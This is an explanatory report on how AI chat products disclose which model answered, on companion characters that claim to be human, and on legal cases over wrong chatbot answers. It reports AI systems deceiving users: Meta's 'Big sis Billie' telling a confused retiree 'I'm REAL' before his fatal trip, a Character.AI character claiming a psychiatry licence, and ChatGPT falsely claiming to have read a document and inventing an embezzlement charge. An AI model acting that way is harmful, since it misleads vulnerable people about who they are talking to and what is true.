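GPT-5's router, which switches between models, failed on launch day, 7 August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that it had been down for "a chunk of the day" and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber", as Axios reported in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The name on the screen was still accurate in a narrow sense, since every model behind it was some form of GPT-5, but users could no longer judge from it what quality of answer to expect. Asking ChatGPT what had gone wrong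 would not have helped, because a model can't observe the router that selects it.

In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Seven weeks later, users were complaining that they couldn't tell which model they were getting.

### Safety routing in September 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the router would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Its only example of a trigger was signs of acute distress. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

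By the end of the month, people who had selected GPT-4o were objecting to replies that seemed to come from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, answered them in a statement that Willison posted on 28 September. Turley said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered the switch, a broader category than acute distress, as The Decoder pointed out. It would include someone calmly describing a funeral, who is not in acute distress. The router now sent such messages to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for those contexts. It decided separately for each message, so a user could get GPT-5 for one reply and GPT-4o for the next.

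*OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* (Nield) reports that the screen did not make it particularly clear when a switch happened, and that users could not turn the routing off. One user quoted there called the model menu "basically UI theater". Some users looked at the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found entries that named "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the answering model when the user had selected GPT-5. An angry user self-published this analysis, and it can't be used to estimate how often the router stepped in. If the data are genuine, though, the name of the answering model was already on the user's computer, and OpenAI only had to display it.

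Turley promised instead that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." OpenAI repeated the promise in its release notes on 3 October, when it again changed which model the router used for conversations involving distress. The router would now use GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster than GPT-5 Thinking and which OpenAI had trained to handle distress as well.

OpenAI can keep its promise and still leave the user with a false belief, because the router handles each message separately. Suppose a user who has selected GPT-4o writes about a parent's death, and GPT-5 answers. The user finds the tone odd and asks, "Which model are you?" That question isn't emotional, so the router may leave it with GPT-4o, which truthfully answers "GPT-4o". The user, who was asking about the previous reply, wrongly concludes that there was no switch. GPT-4o could identify the model behind that reply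 only if its context recorded which model wrote each message, and the usual format labels earlier replies only as the assistant's.

### What a model can know about its own name

A developer chooses its model's name, and the model does not learn that name by learning to predict text. Most of the training text was written before the model existed and contains many names of older models. The developer can train the model on examples that give the right name, or put the name in the system prompt. Without either, two models that learned from the same text and differ mainly in size have little basis for telling themselves apart.

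In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, the four reasoning models mostly named the right model family. All six failures came from OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors. o4-mini called itself Claude Instant once and refused to answer once, while o3 was confused about its identity in three trials and refused to answer in another. The models without reasoning did worse, and the paper concludes that they lack clear recognition of their identities. They included GPT-4o, the main subject of the September complaints. The researchers tested the four reasoning models through the API, the connection that lets other software use a model, so ChatGPT's system prompt would not have been there to help OpenAI's models identify themselves.

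Even a perfect score on this test would do little to help someone detect a switch, because none of the four reasoning models gave its exact name and routers usually switch between models in the same family. "I'm a GPT model made by OpenAI" is true before and after a move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The wrong answers in *Just Ask* and *STEMMA* were also about the developer, and a model that never gets its developer wrong can still be wrong about which model it is.

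The product therefore has to supply the exact name, and doing so once may not be enough. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. The new model received the earlier replies with no indication that another model had written them. That same month, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 mini did not appear in the model menu, so a user told that it had answered might reasonably have thought the name was invented.

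### What users see when a message goes to another model

OpenAI and Anthropic now both display notices when they flag a request about hacking or biology, but OpenAI's first reroutes of this kind mostly came without one. In February 2026, it began rerouting some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users could see the answering model in API logs, but at first only an alpha version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber reports that Codex became slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response, but the log did not include a reason for the switch.

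OpenAI has since added visible checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check may delay a reply and that the product may then withhold it. A June 2026 version of the page listed the notices, including "This content can't be shown" and an offer, which the user can accept or decline, to retry with a faster model that may be less capable. For GPT-6 Astra, Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT and Codex ask the user to review a flagged action before continuing, whereas a task running through the API stops. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 contain nothing on disclosing switches triggered by emotional messages, beyond the promise to answer when asked.

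In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered some requests about developing frontier language models with what Fortune (2026) quotes as "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", without notifying users. The model visibly redirected users who asked about certain cybersecurity and biology topics. Anthropic estimated that the hidden interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days, after researchers protested, it abandoned the approach, apologised and announced that the affected requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

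Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how switching currently works. The user sees a notice, the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, and the model menu changes to that model and stays there. This is much better than a menu that keeps showing the user's original choice. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation.

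Even so, the model may be unable to explain a switch. Anthropic's checks read everything in the context, including memory, files and search results, so a harmless message can trigger them. A user who sees the notice will probably ask what they said wrong. The published prompt for Opus 5 tells it only that a redirect is possible, so it may look for a fault in a harmless message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, if the user returns to the original model, the old request can trigger another switch because it is still part of the conversation.

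### When a filter cuts off a reply

Most chat products stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing. A filter that checks the text as it streams may flag it after the user has already read a paragraph. The product can leave that paragraph on the screen with a notice below it, or remove it. Either way, the product also needs a rule for what to keep in the history it sends to the model with the next message.

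Anthropic leaves this decision to the developers who use its API. When a filter stops a reply, the developer's software receives the text written so far and a stop reason of "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. But the response arrives with a success code rather than an error code, so a developer who checks only for errors will save the partial reply as if it were complete.

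The developer is also responsible for informing the user. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warned that "no additional refusal message is included". The API now supplies a policy category and a short explanation, but both can be empty, and Anthropic still advises developers to write their own message.

To the user, a stop by the filter may look the same as the model declining to help. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: the model writes a refusal as ordinary text, the filter stops the response, or the API returns an error because the request failed its initial checks. When the model reads the conversation later, it can normally see only the refusal it wrote. If a product displays "I can't help with that" in all three cases, users will ask the model to justify filter stops and API errors as if they were its own decisions.

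### Three turns with an unrepaired history

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for five ways to check that their website is secure. A filter misclassifies the answer as hacking advice and stops it after the second item. The interface removes the text and shows a notice, but the product software saves the two items as a finished reply.

| Turn | What the user sees or writes | What the model receives | What the model writes |
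|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for five checks; two appear, then a notice replaces them | The request | Two checks, until the filter stops it |
| 2 | "Why did you delete that?" | The request, the two checks and the question | It deleted nothing, and the checks are still above |
| 3 | "Just put the list in an email to my web developer" | The whole exchange so far | An email presenting two checks as the full list |

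The model's second reply is sensible given its context, but it contradicts what the screen shows. The third does more damage because the web developer gets an incomplete list and, without the original, the owner can't easily spot the omission. A more careful model might notice that the owner had asked for five checks and write the other three, but the filter could stop it again.

With Anthropic's API, the conversation would probably fail at the second turn. Anthropic warns that continuing without resetting the context "will result in continued refusals". The owner would get another notice for asking what happened, and might conclude that the question itself was forbidden.

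Anthropic gives developers the choice of removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or clearing the history entirely, as its sample code does. Clearing everything stops the repeated refusals, but if the earlier conversation stays on the screen, the user can still read messages that are no longer in the model's context. Removing one turn deletes less, but if the user asks "Why did you delete that?", the context contains nothing the question could refer to. Developers could avoid both problems by replacing the blocked exchange with a short note saying that a filter stopped the reply and that the user saw a notice. The model could then explain the missing text, and at the third turn the note would show that there was no list to send.

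The rules change if the developer has set up a fallback model. In a streamed reply, the second model continues from the first model's text. The developer should keep that text in the history but must remove the first model's reasoning and any requests it made for the developer's own tools before the switch. If the reply is not streamed, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts again. A developer who handles every refusal the same way could therefore delete the beginning of a good answer or keep part of a blocked one.

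The API inserts a marker where one model takes over from another, and a product can use it to show a notice. But for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no marker, because no model declined a request on that turn. A product that relies only on the marker will show a notice for the first switch, then display the fallback model's later replies under the original model's name. To prevent this, the developer has to check the model name in every API response.

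### Whether to tell the user

Companies have some good reasons to switch models quietly. Most people don't want to choose a model for every question or wait for an answer. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the GPT-5 router for users on the free and $5 plans, who would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder linked this to people's reluctance to wait several minutes for a reasoning model. A router that interrupted users to explain each decision would lose much of its appeal, but companies could disclose the switch without interrupting anyone by putting a small label on the reply.

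The safety argument is stronger when the user is in distress. A notice that the software has detected a crisis could feel like an accusation, and the person might stop writing just when a careful reply could help. Turley's statement does not include this argument, and how users would react is uncertain. A label showing only the model's name would reveal less, although regular users would soon learn what it meant.

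Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard on different grounds. In a statement reproduced by Willison, it explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust enough takes time. Hidden ones could target requests more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. This was a real advantage, and WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may flag more legitimate requests while the classifiers improve. Anthropic nevertheless called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

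That seems right, because secrecy also affects people whose requests the safeguard never touches. At 0.03% of traffic, about three requests in 10,000 would get a deliberately weakened answer, but a researcher who gets any poor answer can't tell whether it was one of them. Researchers raised this objection about evaluations in particular, where a hidden intervention could be mistaken for a limit of the model. Users who don't know about a switch also won't know to report a false positive, rephrase a legitimate question or apply for the verified access that both companies offer for security work.

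Users mainly need to know which model answered, and a company can tell them without publishing the rule that triggered the switch. The arguments for secrecy are mostly about that rule. OpenAI could put the model's name on every ChatGPT reply, whether or not the router had intervened. It would also need to put the name in the context. Otherwise, a user who sees "GPT-5" on one reply and asks GPT-4o about it may get a confident answer that the label is wrong.

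## Chat characters that claim to be human under an AI label

A user who is misinformed about which model wrote a reply usually still knows that a model wrote it, but companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or adviser, can mislead users into thinking a person did. Meta and Character.AI both put notices in their chats to tell users that they were talking to software, while some of their characters claimed to be real people or licensed doctors. Their models did not need up-to-date information about the product to answer correctly, since "You are talking to an AI" is true in every conversation.

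### Big sis Billie

The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and by early 2025 was having bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger he messaged with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta had made. The company launched the original in 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and deleted it within a year, but kept a variant with a different woman's picture.

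The transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The character soon began to flirt and suggested meeting in person. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He asked where it lived, and it gave him a New York address with an apartment number and a door code. On the evening of 25 March he set off for the train with a suitcase. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

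The chat had an AI label at the top that read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the character's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in smaller type beneath the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. The mark may have been accurate in the sense that Meta ran the profile, but someone wondering whether the woman was real could easily take it to mean she was. The interface therefore gave mixed information even before the model wrote anything.

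The chat appeared in the same inbox as his messages from family and friends, which may have added to the confusion. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the bots seem more human there because people have learned to treat this part of Facebook as personal.

When the family opened Messenger after his fall, his daughter Julie told her mother that Billie was an AI. His wife Linda replied, "It's a what?" Horwitz does not report how Julie knew. If she learned it from the label, the label worked for someone who already knew that such characters existed, but someone who didn't would learn very little from the letters "AI".

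Julie believes her father would probably have stayed at home if the character had not claimed to be real. We can't test that, and he was too determined for his wife or daughter to talk him out of the trip. But he had doubts and raised them with the character. An honest answer would have come when he was asking for one, whereas the label had appeared before he had any reason to wonder.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots tell users they are real people. Its only comment on the character was that Billie is not Jenner and does not claim to be her. Reuters also obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train the bots. The document did not restrict bots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. After Reuters asked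 about it, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children. When Reuters published its report in August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that allowed bots to give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults.

A Reuters reporter tried the characters four months after Wongbandue's death. They often suggested meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real, and Big sis Billie proposed an evening at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. The article does not give a count, but Wongbandue's conversation was clearly not an isolated case.

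### Character.AI's disclaimers and its psychiatrist

On Character.AI, users talk to characters made by the company or by other users. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains that a character's creator supplies its name, a description and some example dialogue. It also quotes a company help page, which assures users that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". The page's address includes the question it was written to answer, about a character that "started speaking as if it were a real person behind the keyboard", so enough users had evidently been wondering about this for the company to prepare a standard reply.

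The company argues that users already know the characters are invented. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, a spokesperson pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat" reminding users that a character is not a real person and that they should not rely on it for professional advice.

The lawsuit behind that statement began when a state investigator tested the site. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how he searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess him for medication, the character replied that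 this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

Emilie then claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a time, and it gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The petition does not mention the disclaimers. Pennsylvania is suing under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids unlicensed people from presenting themselves as authorised to practise medicine. The state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. It is for the court to decide whether a notice elsewhere on the screen changes the legal meaning of Emilie's statements.

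The company's position has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like the premise of a scene, and an actor who plays a doctor on stage isn't practising medicine. The investigator had also created his own character for talking to others on the site, so the model may have had little evidence that he was stepping outside the fiction. Many users want characters to stay in role, and would be annoyed if a detective kept interrupting the story to say it was software.

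But someone who searches for "psychiatry" may be looking for help, and real patients report the symptoms he described. A question about a licence in a particular state also has an obvious practical purpose. The model has only the text to go on and often can't tell a sincere question from a line in a scene. If it wrongly assumes that the user is playing, a person with depression may believe they have found a doctor, which is much worse than spoiling a moment of the story for someone who is playing. The character should therefore answer such questions truthfully unless the user has made it very clear that the questions are part of the story.

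Texas has also opened an investigation into Character.AI bots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky accuses Character.AI of failing to disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the bots are real.

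In December 2025, state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies, citing a report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action on children's accounts at Character.AI. The report found that some bots tried to keep children talking by claiming to be real humans and to feel abandoned. The letter gives no figures for how common this was. Character.AI had by then announced that it was ending open-ended chats for under-18s, though Kentucky alleges that children can still get in with a false date of birth.

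### Why the model follows the persona

According to Kentucky's complaint, when a user sends a message, the model uses the character's "definition" and the chat history to predict what the character would write next. The disclaimer is in neither. The complaint is not a technical specification, and Character.AI's software may add other text to the context, but a notice that exists only in the interface would not reach the model.

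When Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real, such a model would have had in its context a persona written as a human being, in this case an older sister and confidante, and earlier messages in which the character had blushed and confessed its feelings. In the stories and conversations that a model learns from, someone with feelings who is asked "are you real?" is nearly always a person and answers yes. Each message in role makes that answer a more natural continuation.

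Developers can train a model to resist claiming to be human by rewarding it for admitting that it is an AI, even when it is playing a character. Meta's standards did not require this admission, so a contractor who judged replies by them would have had no rule for marking down "I'm REAL".

Putting the notice into the model's context would not be enough to solve the problem and could make it worse. A model told that the user has seen an AI label might treat "I'm real" as harmless role play that the user understands, without any information that the label had scrolled out of sight or that the user had never understood it. The model also needs an instruction, with priority over the persona, to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is human. ChatGPT could not discuss its ads accurately without facts from OpenAI, but a companion character can have the relevant fact and still contradict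 it because its instructions encourage it to stay in role.

### Testing whether people remember the label

We can't infer from the Wongbandue case how many people overlook or forget an AI label once a character contradicts it. Wongbandue was one man with a history of stroke and confusion, and nobody recorded what he noticed on the screen. The lawsuits and the Reuters test document what the bots wrote but don't show what users believed.

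An experiment could vary the label and the character's answer separately to measure how each affects users. Some participants would see a notice only at the start of the chat, and others would have one fixed beside the text box. In each group, the character would admit to being an AI to half of those who asked and deny it to the rest. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants who they thought they had been talking to and whether they would have agreed to a meeting. Better labels might be enough if the fixed label kept beliefs accurate even after a denial, but if it worked only when the character told the truth, regulators would need to focus on the character's answers.

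Healthy adults who sign up for an online study have probably used chatbots before and may suspect from the start that they are talking to one. Testing people with cognitive impairment would be more informative, but researchers would have to briefly deceive the people they want to protect.

The Attorneys General want warnings about harmful output to stay permanently visible on the screen where the user types. The European Commission cautions that too many notices can lead to "banner blindness", when people stop noticing them. Wongbandue's chat had a notice that scrolled away and, apparently, a small label that stayed, so keeping a label visible was not enough for him.

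### Three laws and the character's own denial

Wongbandue died before any of the following laws applied. According to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

| | Who must be told | Reminders | Does a label suffice if the model denies being an AI? |
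|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | Every user of an AI companion, at the start of an interaction but no more than once a day | At least every three hours of continuing use | Apparently yes, under this section |
| California, SB 243 | Users in any chat that would mislead a reasonable person, and all known minors | At least every three hours, for known minors | Uncertain; the notice clause does not address denials |
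| EU, Article 50(1) | Everyone who interacts directly with the system, unless its nature is obvious | Probably needed for companions | No, according to the Commission's guidelines |

New York has the simplest rule. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the operator to state "either verbally or in writing" that the user is not communicating with a human. Meta's label in Wongbandue's chat, "Messages are generated by AI", might not have qualified, because the user has to infer from it that no woman was involved. The section covers only the notification, so an operator that displayed the right sentence and then let the character deny it would seem to comply. The operator might still break the general laws against deceptive practices that the attorneys general cite in their letter.

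The three-hour reminder is also a poor fit for a short conversation. A thousand words take only a few minutes to read, so if Wongbandue had exchanged all his messages in one sitting, he might never have reached the first reminder. If he had spread them over several days, he would have received a new notice each day, which could have helped more.

The words "either verbally or in writing" appear to let an operator deliver the notice as the character's opening message. That could be better than a banner, because the message would be part of the chat history that the model reads. The model could still slip back into role, but the history would show that it had told the user the truth. Only New York's attorney general can seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts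 the maximum at $15,000 a day.

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, as enacted, requires an operator to issue a "clear and conspicuous" notification if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. A character's denial that it is an AI makes it easier to show that a reasonable person would be misled and that the operator therefore owed users a notice. The clause does not forbid the denial itself.

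A plaintiff could argue that a notice isn't clear if the chatbot contradicts it. The operator could reply that "clear" describes only the notice, not the conversation around it. The courts may have to settle this, since California, unlike New York, lets private individuals sue. The "reasonable person" test may also give little protection to someone like Wongbandue, because a company could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" even if he did not.

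The extra protections are for minors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that they are interacting with AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. The reminder must also repeat that the chatbot is not human, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, would have required an opening notice and three-hour reminders for every user, much like New York's law.

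The EU rule goes furthest because it concerns the design of the whole system. Article 50(1) requires providers to build AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. But the Commission expects reminders for AI companions, for children and elderly people, and in conversations involving emotional distress.

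The guidelines also require providers to ensure disclosure whenever a user asks the system about its nature, and whenever the conversation suggests that the user is probably confused about it. By that standard, "I'm REAL" would be a failure even with a perfect label above it. Each of Wongbandue's repeated questions would have required disclosure.

The European Commission does not prescribe how a provider should answer a user who asks whether a chat character is human. A provider might have separate software detect the question and display a notice next to the reply. But if the model still answers that it is human, the user gets two opposite answers and may well believe the more personal one. The guidelines require providers to avoid any risk of deception throughout the interaction, so the safer reading is that the model must also answer truthfully.

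Calling the character fictional would not easily exempt a provider either. The guidelines exempt characters in a single-player video game if it is obvious to all users that the characters are not human. But a provider can't rely on that exemption if the general public, including children or other vulnerable people, can use the system and might not realise this. The exemption is meant for cases that leave "almost no doubt", and a companion that looks like any other contact in a messaging app leaves far more doubt than that.

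The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Companies that breach the duty itself risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The EU gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but it did not delay the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

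Even the strictest of these notices would not address Emilie's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. A character could admit to being an AI every time a user asked and still make that claim, and a user who knows that software can now do many professional tasks might find it quite believable. Pennsylvania's case depends on the false claim to a licence, so it would cover an "AI psychiatrist" that disclosed that it was an AI, provided the court accepts that a company can practise medicine through a chatbot.

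## Accuracy warnings and web pages that the chatbot contradicts

A user who knows that a chatbot is software can still believe its wrong answers. Companies try to prevent this by warning that answers may be inaccurate, and often by linking to pages where the user can check them. Courts have considered such precautions in two cases where a chatbot got something wrong. A Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada in 2024, although the airline had linked to the correct rule, and an American court ruled in 2025 for OpenAI, which had warned its user several times.

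### Air Canada's refund rule

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, according to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page on the subject, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

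Moffatt booked an outbound flight for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return flight for 845.38. An Air Canada employee estimated by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

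Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

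The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it had not given the tribunal a copy.

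Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. He made two $10 arithmetic errors, one in adding the two ticket prices (which total $1,640.36, not $1,630.36) and one in the reduced fares, so Moffatt received $20 less than Rivers's own method would have given.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older type that selects from replies written in advance. The ruling doesn't depend on the technology, though, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

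### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a news site about guns, and in 2023 he was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 he asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of the chat. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, which was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

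Riehl sent the link again. This time ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. When Riehl later challenged ChatGPT, it insisted that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" against Walters.

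ChatGPT had therefore given two opposite answers about its abilities within a few messages, although the product had not changed. The first answer was an accurate warning, but the model effectively withdrew it as soon as Riehl repeated the request.

Riehl never published the story. He established within an hour and a half that it was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, as Walters (2025) noted in a later brief. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) counts three independent grounds for her decision.

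Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit existed. OpenAI had also warned him in its terms of use and in a line directly below the text box, which read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A log-in notice, which OpenAI quoted in another filing, said that the system was "not intended to give advice".

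The judge also found no evidence of fault. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for mistakes no matter how careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Finally, the claim failed on damages, because Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

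The expert evidence used the chatbot's inconsistency in OpenAI's favour. According to the ABA Journal, the expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, adds that the court cited evidence that Riehl's prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings contributed to the false output. That is a reasonable point about an experienced user who had the real complaint, but it would be harsh to say the same of someone who took the later "yes" to mean that ChatGPT had opened the link after all.

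OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that even Riehl suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. He searched online for the accusations before dismissing them.

### Why Moffatt won and Walters lost

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The customer who used the chatbot | A man whom the chatbot described to somebody else |
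| What the chatbot got wrong | Its own company's refund rule | The contents of a lawsuit |
| What the user had to check it against | A link to the correct rule | The complaint itself, and repeated warnings |
| Whether the user believed it | Yes | No, apart from a passing suspicion |
| Financial loss | $650.88, as the tribunal calculated it | None |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |

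The difference in what the two users believed probably explains the different outcomes better than the warnings do. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid too much for two flights. Riehl checked what the chatbot told him, and nobody thought worse of Walters, who would have had no damages to claim even without the warnings. Goldman's blog describes the case as too weak to offer more than limited guidance, but notes that if disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, bringing similar cases would be pointless.

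It also matters whether the company is an authority on the subject. Air Canada is the authority on its own refunds, so a customer can hardly look for a better source, but OpenAI had no such authority on a lawsuit in Washington state.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters had compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that the story might not be true, and had argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be a defence. This is a good objection to the general warning below the text box, which appears whether an answer is true or invented. It is much weaker against ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, because that statement concerned the document Riehl was asking about. The judge relied on both, so we don't know whether the general warning would have been enough alone.

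*Moffatt* also does not settle how much an accuracy warning protects a company, because the decision mentions a link but no such warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that speak for organisations, nevertheless cites the case as a sign that disclosure gives a company little legal protection. If Air Canada had written beside the chat that the linked page prevailed over the chatbot, Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot would have been harder to defend. Rivers might still have asked why customers should have to check the chatbot's answers against the page.

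Later cases may test the general warning more directly. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) lists the eighth and ninth US libel claims over AI output. The plaintiffs allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. A reader of such a summary has fewer clues that it is wrong than Riehl did, because the person and the documents exist, and following a link might seem to confirm the story.

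### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. A press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup found it advising businesses to break the law. For example, it said a shop could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020.

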